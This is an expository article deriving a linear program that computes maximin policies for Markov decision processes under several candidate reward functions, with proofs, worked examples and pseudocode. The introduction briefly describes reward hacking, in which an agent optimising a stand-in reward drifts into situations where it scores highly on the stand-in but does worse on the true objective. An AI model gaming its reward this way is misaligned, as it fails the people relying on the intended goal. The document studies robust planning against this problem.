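# Computing maximin policies over a set of reward functions by linear programming

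## The problem and what must be known to solve it

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose responses are partly random. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and planning usually means finding the behaviour that collects the most reward on average. Maximin planning is for a planner who has several candidate reward functions and cannot tell which to trust. It seeks the behaviour whose lowest average total reward across the candidates is as high as possible. When the planner knows the environment and the list of candidates is finite, this behaviour can be found by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems routinely.

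The right reward function is often uncertain. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observed that people often tweak the rewards until the agent behaves as they intended, and that its behaviour is quite sensitive to the details. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe how a stand-in reward can agree well with the true reward in the situations that some existing behaviour leads to, yet differ from it without limit elsewhere. An agent that optimises the stand-in hard may end up in those other situations, where it scores highly on the stand-in but does worse on the true reward than the existing behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking.

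### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and chooses an action $a$, and chance then moves it to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities depend on the current state and action only, not on how the agent got there; that is what "Markov" means. A starting distribution $p_0$ gives the probability of each state at step 0. The reward function pays $r(s,a)$ whenever the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. (If the payment also depends on the next state, its average over next states can stand in for it without changing any expected total.)

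A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. The rule may use everything the agent has seen and done so far, but a stationary policy uses only the current state. A deterministic policy never randomises, so a policy that is both stationary and deterministic is a table with one action per state.

The return of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. Writing $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$,

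$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1/2$, successive steps have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. In general the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the return of an agent that earns 1 at every step. A value of $\gamma$ close to 1 describes a far-sighted agent, but most algorithms then take longer to run, because their computing time grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, as Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Some authors, including Liu and colleagues, multiply the return by $1-\gamma$, which shrinks all returns by the same factor and changes no decision. The return is an expectation, so individual runs vary around it, and a policy with a high return can still have an unlucky run.

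With a single reward function, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, and simple procedures such as value iteration find it. With several reward functions, there may be no deterministic optimal policy and no policy that is optimal from every starting state.

### The maximin objective

Let $r_1, \dots, r_K$ be the candidate rewards, and let $V_k(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ when $r_k$ is the reward function. The problem is

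$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{1 \le k \le K}\ V_k(\pi).$$

A policy's worst case is its lowest return across the candidate reward functions. A maximin policy is one with the highest worst case, and the return in that worst case is the maximin value.

An alternative is to maximise a weighted average of the candidates' returns, $\sum_k w_k V_k(\pi)$, where the weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ add up to 1. This is much easier because expectations are linear, so the weighted average is the return under the single reward function $\sum_k w_k r_k$, and any ordinary MDP algorithm can maximise it. The minimum does not reduce to a single reward function in this way, because which candidate is least favourable depends on the whole policy. The planner therefore cannot fix one reward function first and optimise afterwards.

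Maximizing the average and maximizing the minimum can also lead to different policies. In an average, a large gain under one candidate reward function can offset a total loss under another. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) argues that a weighted sum with sensible-looking weights can still leave one of the returns very small, and that nobody can tell beforehand whether it will. Its example is an MDP with one state and three actions. At each step, the first action gives 3 under one reward function and 0 under the other, the second gives 0 and 3, and the third gives 1 under both. With equal weights, the first two actions average 1.5 per step and the third averages 1, so a planner that maximizes the average can take the first action forever, and it gets nothing if the second reward function is the right one. Taking the third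 action forever guarantees a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$ whichever is right.

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives a smaller example of what an agent gives up for the maximin guarantee. The agent chooses between a top route, which earns 100 under the first reward function and 70 under the second, and a bottom route, which earns 90 under both. Maximin chooses the bottom route, giving up 10 under the first reward function to gain 20 under the second. A planner that maximizes the weighted average makes the same choice if the first reward function has a weight below two thirds, and chooses the top route if the weight is higher. The average is the natural objective when the planner has probabilities it trusts. Maximin is attractive when any probabilities would be made up, because it doesn't need them.

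### A two-state example

An MDP with two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, shows most of what happens in larger ones. The discount factor is $\gamma = 1/2$, and the agent starts in $s_0$. Action $a$ keeps it there, and action $b$ moves it to $s_1$, an absorbing state that it can never leave. The first candidate reward function, $r_1$, gives 1 for each step the agent stays in $s_0$ and 0 otherwise. The second, $r_2$, gives 3 for each step it spends in $s_1$ and 0 otherwise.

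| State | Action | Next state | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a$ | $s_0$ | 1 | 0 |
| $s_0$ | $b$ | $s_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | either | $s_1$ | 0 | 3 |

Take the policy "always $a$". The agent never leaves $s_0$, so

$$V_1 = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots = 2, \qquad V_2 = 0.$$

Under "always $b$" the agent earns nothing at step 0, whichever candidate is right, and is in $s_1$ from step 1 onwards:

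$$V_1 = 0, \qquad V_2 = 0 + \tfrac32 + \tfrac34 + \cdots = 3.$$

The policy "always $a$" gives the pair of returns $(2, 0)$, and "always $b$" gives $(0, 3)$, so each has a worst case of 0. These are in effect the only stationary deterministic policies, because the choice of action in $s_1$ makes no difference.

Averaging the reward functions does not guarantee a positive return. With equal weights, "always $a$" is worth 1 and "always $b$" is worth 1.5, so the planner picks "always $b$", which earns nothing if $r_1$ is right. With a weight of 4/5 on $r_1$, the values are 1.6 and 0.6, so the planner picks "always $a$", which earns nothing if $r_2$ is right. Some policies do guarantee more than zero, but they have to use both actions in $s_0$.

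### What the planner has to supply

The states and actions must be given as an explicit, finite list, so raw camera images or continuous positions must first be grouped into finitely many states. Even a thousand states with ten actions each make ten thousand state-action pairs, and every pair needs a distribution over next states and one number from each candidate reward function.

The planner must know the transition probabilities. This assumption is reasonable in the problem that gave rise to the method, in which a robot crosses a building it has already mapped (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, 2003). Park and colleagues point out that the linear program needs both the rewards and the transition probabilities in advance, and they develop a learning algorithm for agents that have neither. The planner also chooses the discount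 factor.

The starting distribution matters little with one reward function, but with several, the best policy can depend on it. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and $\gamma = 0$, so only the first step counts. The version here keeps only the two extreme reward functions. In the first state, the better action gives 1 under the first candidate and 0 under the second. In the second state, the agent can play safe, for 0 under both, or gamble, for −1 under the first candidate and +1 under the second. An agent that always starts in the second state should play safe, because any gambling makes its worst case negative. If it instead starts in either state with probability 1/2, playing safe gives 1/2 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, so its worst case is 0. Gambling half the time it is in the second state gives 1/4 under both, which is better. Under the first candidate,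 the expected reward from the first state more than offsets the expected loss from gambling in the second, even though any single run visits only one of them.

The planner also needs the candidate rewards, which must be on a common scale. With a single reward function, multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the optimal policies. Taking the minimum over several candidates, however, means comparing their returns directly. Restating $r_1$ in cents while leaving $r_2$ in dollars multiplies $V_1$ by 100, which may change which candidate is least favourable and therefore which policy is chosen. Before computing anything, the planner must use judgement to settle where the candidates come from and what makes their scales comparable.

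### The order of moves

The maximum is outside the minimum in the formula because the planner commits to a policy before one of the candidates becomes the reward function. That candidate then stays fixed for the whole run. The agent sees the states it passes through and remembers its actions, but it does not see the rewards, so it cannot work out during the run which candidate applies.

McMahan and colleagues call this the "no observation, single play" formulation. Their robot has to reach a goal while an opponent tries to watch it with a few cameras or other sensors. The robot knows what each possible sensor placement would cover, so it has one cost function per placement. But it cannot detect the sensors, so it must choose its route, or its probabilities over routes, without ever learning where they are. Under this assumption, the planning problem can be solved in polynomial time, whereas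 an agent that could see its costs would face a kind of hidden-information problem that is hard to solve.

It matters just as much that one candidate applies throughout. If the least favourable candidate could change at every step in the two-state example, action $a$ would yield the smaller of 1 and 0, state $s_1$ would yield the smaller of 0 and 3, and every policy would be worth exactly zero, so the planner would have no reason to prefer any of them. Huang and colleagues distinguish their method, which applies a single reward function to the whole MDP, from an earlier one that took the worst case step by step or trajectory by trajectory, "maybe too pessimistically".

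Once the policy is fixed, an opponent who draws a candidate reward function at random cannot push the expected return below the lowest of the $V_k(\pi)$, because an average is never smaller than its smallest term. As McMahan and colleagues note, the expected return is the same whether the opponent draws once at the start or draws independently from the same distribution at each step. Choosing at each step is ruinous only when the opponent can adapt each choice to what the agent is doing at that moment.

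When rewards are uncertain, the adversary represents the planner's ignorance and need not exist. The same formula also applies when the rewards are known. McMahan and colleagues imagine a welding robot in a competition with three judges, who care about speed, power consumption and precision. Any judge can eliminate the robot, so it should maximise the lowest of its three scores. Park and colleagues interpret the minimum as fairness among several goals that the planner actually has.

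### Where the problem comes from

The 2003 paper by McMahan and colleagues already contains the linear program, written for minimising costs. Changing the sign turns costs into rewards. They used their methods to plan for robots playing laser tag.

Syed and Schapire arrived at the same structure from apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns to act by watching an expert. They treated it as a game in which the environment picks the weights of a reward function built from known features, and the apprentice tries to beat the expert by as much as possible under the worst choice of weights. Without an expert to compare against, the game becomes the pure maximin problem.

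Huang and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety, where the worry is that an agent with a misspecified reward function will cause harm that its designers overlooked. Their candidates are all the reward functions under which an observed expert would be close to optimal. They no longer aim to match the expert. In the two-route example, the expert takes the top route and the maximin policy takes the other one. Liu and colleagues continue this work, but their candidates are all the reward functions that have a given correlation with a stand-in reward, and their policies are neural networks.

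Grand-Clément's lecture notes, dated November 2026, collect the results on uncertain rewards in one notation and credit the basic model to the 2003 paper. They also compare it with the better-known problem in which the transition probabilities are uncertain. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle because the return is linear in the rewards but, in general, not in the transition probabilities.

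## Replacing policies by occupancy measures

The return is linear in the rewards, but the planner does not choose the rewards. It chooses the policy, and the return is usually not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose that in the two-state example the agent takes action $a$ with probability $q$ on every visit to $s_0$. It is still there at step $t$ with probability $q^t$, so every power of $q$ enters the return:

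$$V_1 = q + \frac{q^2}{2} + \frac{q^3}{4} + \cdots = \frac{2q}{2-q}.$$

At $q=0$ and $q=1$ the returns are 0 and 2, which average to 1. Halfway between, at $q=1/2$, the return is only 2/3. The curve sags below the straight line that joins its ends, so $V_1$ is not concave, and concavity is what standard convex optimisation needs when it maximises a function. (The other return, $V_2 = 6(1-q)/(2-q)$, happens to be concave.)

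With more states, the return also contains products of the action probabilities chosen in different states. In a five-state MDP that Grand-Clément uses as an example, the agent makes at most two choices that matter, and the return contains the product of the two action probabilities. Longer problems produce higher-order products.

The powers and products come from the choice of variables, and they disappear if the planner describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state.

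### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the vector with one entry for each state-action pair,

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The occupancy measure $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, where a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. Equivalently, if every run had a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step, $x(s,a)$ would be the undiscounted expected number of visits before the run ended.

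In the two-state example, the two actions in $s_1$ have the same effect, so we only need to track their total, $x(s_1)$. The policy "always $a$" has $x(s_0,a)=2$ and zeros elsewhere, while "always $b$" has $x(s_0,b)=1$ and $x(s_1)=1$. The entries of any occupancy measure add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 here.

Many texts, including *Lecture 3* (Cevher, 2025) and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025), multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to 1. Each entry is then the probability of finding the agent at that state-action pair at a random time step, where later steps are less likely to be drawn. Either convention works, but a formula copied from one into the other will be off by a factor of $1-\gamma$, a hundredfold error at $\gamma = 0.99$.

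To get the return, take the expected reward at each step and swap the order of the sums:

$$V_k(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} r_k(s,a)\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a) = \sum_{s,a} r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

The swap is valid because the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. The return is now the sum of the entries of $x$, weighted by the rewards, and the same $x$ can be used for every candidate reward function.

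Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, mention the extreme case of a reward function that is 1 for a single state-action pair and 0 for all others. A policy's return under this reward function equals that pair's entry of $x$. So two policies have the same return under every reward function if and only if they have the same occupancy measure.

### The flow constraints

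Not every vector of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. An agent cannot spend all its time in $s_1$ if it starts in $s_0$. To find out which vectors are possible, add up the visits to one state $s$ over all actions, and set step 0 apart from the rest:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_{t+1}=s).$$

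The first term on the right is the chance of starting in $s$. The factor $\gamma$ in front of the second appears because the sum now counts from step 1. To be in $s$ at step $t+1$, the agent must have been in some state $s'$ at step $t$, taken some action $a'$ there, and then moved to $s$. That last move has probability $P(s \mid s',a')$, whatever happened earlier. Summing over all pairs $(s',a')$ and all steps gives

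$$\sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \qquad \text{for every state } s.$$

These equations, together with $x(s,a) \ge 0$, are the flow constraints. The left side is the discounted number of visits to $s$. The right side is the sum of the starts in $s$ and the discounted arrivals from all states, including $s$ itself when the agent stays there.

For the two-state example the constraints are

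$$x(s_0,a) + x(s_0,b) = 1 + \tfrac12 x(s_0,a), \qquad x(s_1) = \tfrac12 x(s_0,b) + \tfrac12 x(s_1).$$

The second simplifies to $x(s_1) = x(s_0,b)$, and the first to $\tfrac12 x(s_0,a) + x(s_0,b) = 1$. Both deterministic policies satisfy them.

The total needs no separate constraint, because adding the equations over all states gives $\sum x = 1 + \gamma \sum x$, and so $\sum x = 1/(1-\gamma)$. If a computed $x$ has a different total, the transition table or the discounting contains a mistake.

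### The correspondence theorem

The derivation shows that occupancy measures satisfy the flow constraints. The planner also needs the reverse, or else an optimiser might return a vector that no policy can produce. Syed and colleagues prove both directions. If $x$ satisfies the flow constraints, it is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}.$$

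Conversely, if $x$ is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, then $x$ satisfies the flow constraints, and the ratio equals that policy in every state the agent can reach.

The proof uses a second set of equations, which belong to one fixed stationary policy $\pi$:

$$x(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\Big[p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the discounted number of visits to $s$, and the policy divides those visits among the actions. The occupancy measure of $\pi$ satisfies these equations by the same argument as before. Summing them over $a$ gives back the flow constraints, which proves the converse.

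For the other direction, the equations must have only one solution. Suppose there were two, and let $d$ be their difference. The starting distribution cancels, leaving

$$d(s,a) = \gamma\,\pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Take absolute values and add over all pairs $(s,a)$. The action probabilities sum to 1 over $a$, and the transition probabilities sum to 1 over $s$, so $\sum|d| \le \gamma\sum|d|$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $d$ must be zero. (Syed and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that the matrix of the system is invertible.)

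Now let $x$ be any solution of the flow constraints, and define $\pi$ by the ratio. Then $x(s,a)$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$ times $\sum_b x(s,b)$, and by the flow constraints that sum equals the bracketed expression. So $x$ solves the equations for $\pi$. The only solution of those equations is the occupancy measure of $\pi$, so $x$ is that occupancy measure.

The theorem is older than this proof, since Syed and colleagues point to an equivalent result in a 2002 handbook on MDPs. They credit the linear program for a single reward function to Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*. Milosevic and Scherf cite both that textbook and Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the same program.

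By the theorem, the planner can search for the best $x$ and then compute the policy from it. Conversely, for a given stationary policy, the equations above are a linear system whose solution is $x$, so the planner can compute the policy's returns under all candidate reward functions without simulating it.

### States with no visits

When the total for a state is zero, the ratio is 0/0. The agent never reaches that state, so the action probabilities there don't affect $x$ or any of the returns. Grand-Clément gives all actions equal probability in such states.

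This is harmless in the model. But a real agent may reach such a state because the transition probabilities were slightly wrong, and it would then act at random. Specifying a cautious fallback action is better, and does not reduce expected reward in the model.

Numerical solvers often return something like $10^{-12}$ where the exact answer is zero, and the ratio of two such numbers is noise. The code should treat any total below a small tolerance as zero and use the fallback action. States with $p_0(s)$ well above the tolerance don't have this problem, because the flow constraints keep their totals at $p_0(s)$ or more. Giving every state a small starting probability would therefore remove the gaps, but with several candidates it may also change which policy is best in the states that matter.

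### Policies that use memory

The recovered policies are stationary, which suffices even though the maximin problem also allows policies with memory. The derivation of the flow constraints assumed that the environment is Markov, but not that the policy is. The occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy therefore also satisfies the constraints, and by the theorem there is a stationary policy with the same $x$. According to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), Borkar published a proof in 1988 that covers countably many states.

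*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) illustrates the result with a single state in which one action loops and the other ends the run, and a policy that loops a fixed number of times and then leaves. In the two-state example, the corresponding policy with one loop takes $a$ at step 0 and $b$ at step 1. Its discounted visits to $s_0$ are $x(s_0,a)=1$ and $x(s_0,b)=1/2$, so the equivalent stationary policy takes $a$ with probability 2/3. This probability depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$ instead of $1/2$, the visits are 1 and 0.9, and the probability is about 0.53.

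The two policies have the same expected returns, but their returns can be distributed differently. Under $r_1$ the timed policy earns exactly 1 on every run. The stationary policy also averages 1, but it earns nothing on a third of runs and 1.5 or more on four ninths of them. A planner who cares about the spread of outcomes or the order of events therefore cannot work with $x$ alone. Laroche and colleagues add that an agent that carries its memory from one run into the next has no single occupancy measure, so the result does not cover agents that keep learning between runs.

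### The shape of the feasible set

Finitely many linear equations and inequalities define the feasible set, and the fixed total keeps it bounded. The set is therefore a polytope, the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. In the two-state example, it is the line segment from the occupancy measure of "always $a$" to that of "always $b$".

A corner of a polytope is a point that does not lie strictly between two of its other points. Here the corners are exactly the occupancy measures of stationary deterministic policies. The proof uses a standard test for corners, stated in Kallenberg's *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (1983). If the flow constraints are written in matrix form, with one row per state and one column per state-action pair, then a feasible $x$ is a corner if and only if the columns for its positive entries are linearly independent.

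If the agent visits $m$ states under a corner $x$, the columns of the positive entries of $x$ have zeros in the rows of all the other states, because the agent never moves there. These columns are independent because $x$ is a corner, so there are at most $m$ of them. Each of the $m$ visited states needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one, and the policy takes a single action there.

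Conversely, the occupancy measure $x$ of a deterministic policy is a corner. Suppose $x$ lay strictly between two distinct feasible points $y$ and $z$. Since no entry can be negative, $y$ and $z$ must be zero wherever $x$ is zero. Both therefore use only the policy's actions, so both solve its equations. Those equations have only one solution, so $y$ and $z$ both equal $x$, which contradicts the assumption that they are distinct.

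Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove the first half for much more general state spaces. Every finite corner still comes from a stationary deterministic policy, even though some policies may have infinite occupancy measures.

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so a single reward function always has an optimal policy that never randomises. The lowest of several returns is not a linear function of $x$, so its maximum may lie between corners, and a maximin policy may have to randomise.

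The polytope has a huge number of corners, but relatively few linear constraints describe it. With a thousand states and ten actions in each, there are $10^{1000}$ stationary deterministic policies, while the flow constraints are a thousand equations in ten thousand non-negative unknowns. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, use this compact description to solve a game in which preferences between pairs of outcomes replace rewards. The standard linear program for the game grows with the number of deterministic policies. Their program uses flow constraints for average rewards and has $|S||A|+|S|+1$ variables.

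### Converting a mixed policy

A mixed policy draws one policy at random before the run and then follows it throughout. Several algorithms for this kind of problem, including the one in Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper, compute a sequence of policies and return a random draw from it. In their 2008 paper, Syed and colleagues prefer stationary policies, which are simpler to describe and prescribe more natural behaviour, and they give a general method for converting mixed policies into stationary ones.

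Suppose the mixed policy follows $\pi_j$ with probability $\lambda_j$, and let $x_j$ be the occupancy measure of $\pi_j$. The expected visits of the mixed policy are the weighted average

$$x(s,a) = \sum_j \lambda_j x_j(s,a).$$

Each $x_j$ satisfies the flow constraints, which are linear, and the weights add up to 1, so their weighted average satisfies the constraints too. The usual ratio then gives a stationary policy with the same return under every candidate reward function.

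In the two-state example, suppose the agent chooses "always $a$" with probability 0.6 and "always $b$" with probability 0.4. The average occupancy measure has $x(s_0,a) = 0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, $x(s_0,b) = 0.4$ and $x(s_1) = 0.4$. The agent makes 1.6 discounted visits to $s_0$ and takes $a$ on 1.2 of them, so the stationary policy with this occupancy measure takes $a$ in $s_0$ with probability $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$.

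It is tempting to skip the occupancy measures and average the action probabilities instead, which would give 0.6. That is a different policy, with different returns:

| Policy | $x(s_0,a)$ | $x(s_0,b)$ | $x(s_1)$ | $V_1$ | $V_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed, 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Stationary, $a$ with probability 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
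| Stationary, $a$ with probability 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.71 |

The naive average lowers the worst case from 1.2 to 0.86 because the two policies do not visit $s_0$ equally often. At step 0, the mixed policy takes $a$ with probability 0.6. But if the agent is still in $s_0$ at step 1, the draw must have been "always $a$", so it takes $a$ from then on. Averaging the occupancy measures gives those later visits the correct weight.

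The conversion requires the occupancy measure of every policy in the mixture, and finding each one means solving a linear system. Conversely, any policy has the same returns as some mixture of deterministic policies, because every polytope consists of the weighted averages of its corners, and the corners here are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

### Finite horizons and average rewards

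If the run lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, the planner keeps a separate vector for each step, with $x_t(s,a) = \Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$. The flow constraints link each step to the next:

$$\sum_a x_0(s,a) = p_0(s), \qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,x_t(s',a').$$

No discounting is necessary, each $x_t$ sums to 1, and the return is the sum of $r_k(s,a)\,x_t(s,a)$ over all steps and state-action pairs. The ratio $x_t(s,a)/\sum_b x_t(s,b)$ gives a policy that depends on the step number. Grand-Clément points out that this is the same as giving the agent a fresh copy of the state set at every step and using a stationary policy on the copies. The linear program grows with the number of steps, so a hundred steps with a thousand states and ten actions require a million variables.

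When the planner cares about the long-run average reward per step, $x(s,a)$ becomes the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends taking $a$ in $s$. The starting distribution and the discount factor both drop out of the flow constraints:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a'), \qquad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1.$$

The total now needs its own equation, because summing the others gives only $\sum x = \sum x$. Under some history-dependent policies the long-run fractions do not converge, so these policies have no occupancy measure. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider only policies for which the fractions converge. They also assume that the MDP is unichain, meaning that under every stationary deterministic policy there is one group of states that the agent eventually enters and never leaves, wherever it starts. The correspondence theorem then still holds, the corners still come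 from deterministic policies, and the starting distribution no longer matters.

The two-state example is not unichain, because under "always $a$" the agent stays in whichever state it starts in. The average-reward constraints force $x(s_0,b)=0$ but allow any split between $x(s_0,a)$ and $x(s_1)$, including an even one. For the even split, the ratio gives a policy that always takes $a$ in $s_0$. Starting from $s_0$, that policy never reaches $s_1$, so it does not achieve the split. No other stationary policy does either, because any positive probability of taking $b$ eventually moves the agent to $s_1$ for good. A mixed policy that draws "always $a$" or "always $b$" with equal probability does achieve the even split, so here a mixed policy has no stationary equivalent. Kallenberg describes the same problem in average-reward problems with additional constraints, which in general have no stationary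 optimal policy unless the MDP is unichain.

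## Writing and solving the linear program for a finite set of rewards

In terms of occupancy measures, the planner looks for the $x$ that satisfies the flow constraints and makes the smallest of the $K$ returns $\sum r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ as large as possible. Each return is linear in $x$. The smallest of them is not, because it has a kink wherever the least favourable candidate changes, and the objective of a linear program cannot have kinks. One extra variable, $t$, gets round this:

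$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & t \\
\text{subject to}\quad & t \le \sum_{s,a} r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) && \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K, \\
& \sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') && \text{for every state } s, \\
& x(s,a) \ge 0 && \text{for every } s, a.
\end{aligned}
$$

The program has $|S||A|+1$ unknowns, $|S|$ equations and $K$ inequalities, not counting the sign conditions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 candidate reward functions, it has 10,001 unknowns, 1,000 equations and 20 inequalities. Each additional candidate adds only one inequality.

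Grand-Clément states the program in this form. The 2003 version by McMahan and colleagues minimises a variable $z$ that no candidate's cost may exceed. Syed and colleagues also subtract the expert's estimated return from the right-hand side of each inequality, which gives each candidate its own baseline and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

### Why the extra variable works

For a fixed $x$, the largest $t$ that satisfies all $K$ inequalities is the smallest of the $K$ returns, which is the worst-case return of the corresponding policy. Maximising over $t$ and $x$ together therefore finds the policy with the highest worst-case return.

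The same method fails for a planner who wants to maximize the highest return. If $t$ must lie below every return, the program maximizes the lowest return again. If $t$ must lie above every return, the program is unbounded because $t$ can grow without limit. The program would need $t$ to lie below at least one return, which linear constraints cannot express. In the two-state example, "always $a$" has returns $(2,0)$, so $t=2$ should be allowed, and "always $b$" has returns $(0,3)$, so $t=3$ should be allowed. Linear constraints that allow both points also allow the point halfway between them, which has returns $(1, 1.5)$ and $t=2.5$, even though the highest return there is only 1.5.

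This particular problem can be solved easily another way, by solving $K$ ordinary MDPs, one per candidate reward, and keeping the best result. In general, the extra variable works when the optimisation moves it to the limit set by its inequalities, as happens when maximising a minimum or, in the version with costs, minimising a maximum.

### Solving the two-state example

In the two-state example, the program is to maximise $t$ subject to

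$$t \le x(s_0,a), \qquad t \le 3x(s_1), \qquad \tfrac12 x(s_0,a) + x(s_0,b) = 1, \qquad x(s_1) = x(s_0,b),$$

with all visits non-negative. Write $x$ for $x(s_0,a)$. The equations give $x(s_0,b) = x(s_1) = 1 - x/2$, so $x$ can be any number from 0 to 2, and the returns are

$$V_1 = x, \qquad V_2 = 3 - 1.5x.$$

The return $V_1 = x$ rises with $x$ and the return $V_2 = 3 - 1.5x$ falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Solving $x = 3 - 1.5x$ gives $x = 1.2$, and the maximin value is also 1.2.

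The remaining visits are $x(s_0,b) = x(s_1) = 0.4$. The stationary policy with these visits takes $a$ in $s_0$ with probability 0.75. It is equivalent to drawing "always $a$" with probability 0.6 and "always $b$" with probability 0.4. No policy guarantees more than this one.

The two returns are equal here, and Park and colleagues likewise draw the maximin point on the line where two returns are equal. Returns are often equal at the optimum, but not always. If $V_1$ is strictly below $V_2$ at the optimum, no small change to $x$ can raise $V_1$, because it would also raise the worst case. Since $V_1$ is linear and the feasible set is convex, no large change can raise it either, so the policy is already optimal for $r_1$ alone. For instance, if $r_2$ were 3 in both states, its return would be 6 under every policy, and the maximin policy would be "always $a$", with returns $(2,6)$. With many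 candidate rewards, several returns are usually above $t$.

The program can also find policies that are easy to overlook. In the one-state example from Park and colleagues, the actions pay $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$ per step, and taking the third forever guarantees $1/(1-\gamma)$. Write $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for the visits to the three actions. The inequalities are $t \le 3x_1 + x_3$ and $t \le 3x_2 + x_3$, and the visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the inequalities gives

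$$2t \le 3x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 = \frac{3}{1-\gamma} - x_3.$$

So $t$ is at most $1.5/(1-\gamma)$, and it reaches that value only if $x_3 = 0$ and $x_1 = x_2$. Choosing between the first two actions with equal probability guarantees 50% more than always choosing the third action, which looks safe.

### From arrays to a policy

The pseudocode below takes the transition table, the candidate rewards, the starting distribution, the discount factor, and a fallback action for each state that the agent never visits.

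```
input: P[s,a,s'], r[k,s,a], p0[s], gamma, fallback[s], tol

variables: x[s,a] >= 0 for all s, a
           t free (any sign)

maximise t subject to
    for every k:  t - sum_{s,a} r[k,s,a] * x[s,a] <= 0
    for every s:  sum_a x[s,a]
                  - gamma * sum_{s',a'} P[s',a',s] * x[s',a'] = p0[s]

set any slightly negative x[s,a] to 0

for every s:
    n = sum_a x[s,a]
    if n > tol:  policy[s,a] = x[s,a] / n   for all a
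    else:        policy[s,fallback[s]] = 1, all other actions 0

return policy, x, t
```

Some solvers, including SciPy's `linprog`, minimise by default and assume that every variable is non-negative. The code must then minimise $-t$ and declare $t$ free. If $t is left non-negative, the solver will report that no solution exists whenever the maximin value is negative, as it is when all the rewards are costs with a minus sign. The order of the indices in $P$ can also cause trouble. The equation for state $s$ counts arrivals in $s$, so $s$ is the last index there, whereas in most planning code the current state comes first.

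Solvers stop when $x$ is close enough to the optimum, so it matters whether the policy recovered from such an $x$ is also nearly optimal. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) shows, for a single reward function and a finite horizon, that if a feasible $x$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best value, so is every policy recovered from it, whatever that policy does in unvisited states. The same holds for the maximin program, because the returns of the recovered policy are exactly the sums in the inequalities. Both results assume that $x$ satisfies the flow constraints exactly, but a solver satisfies them only up to rounding.

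### Checks after solving

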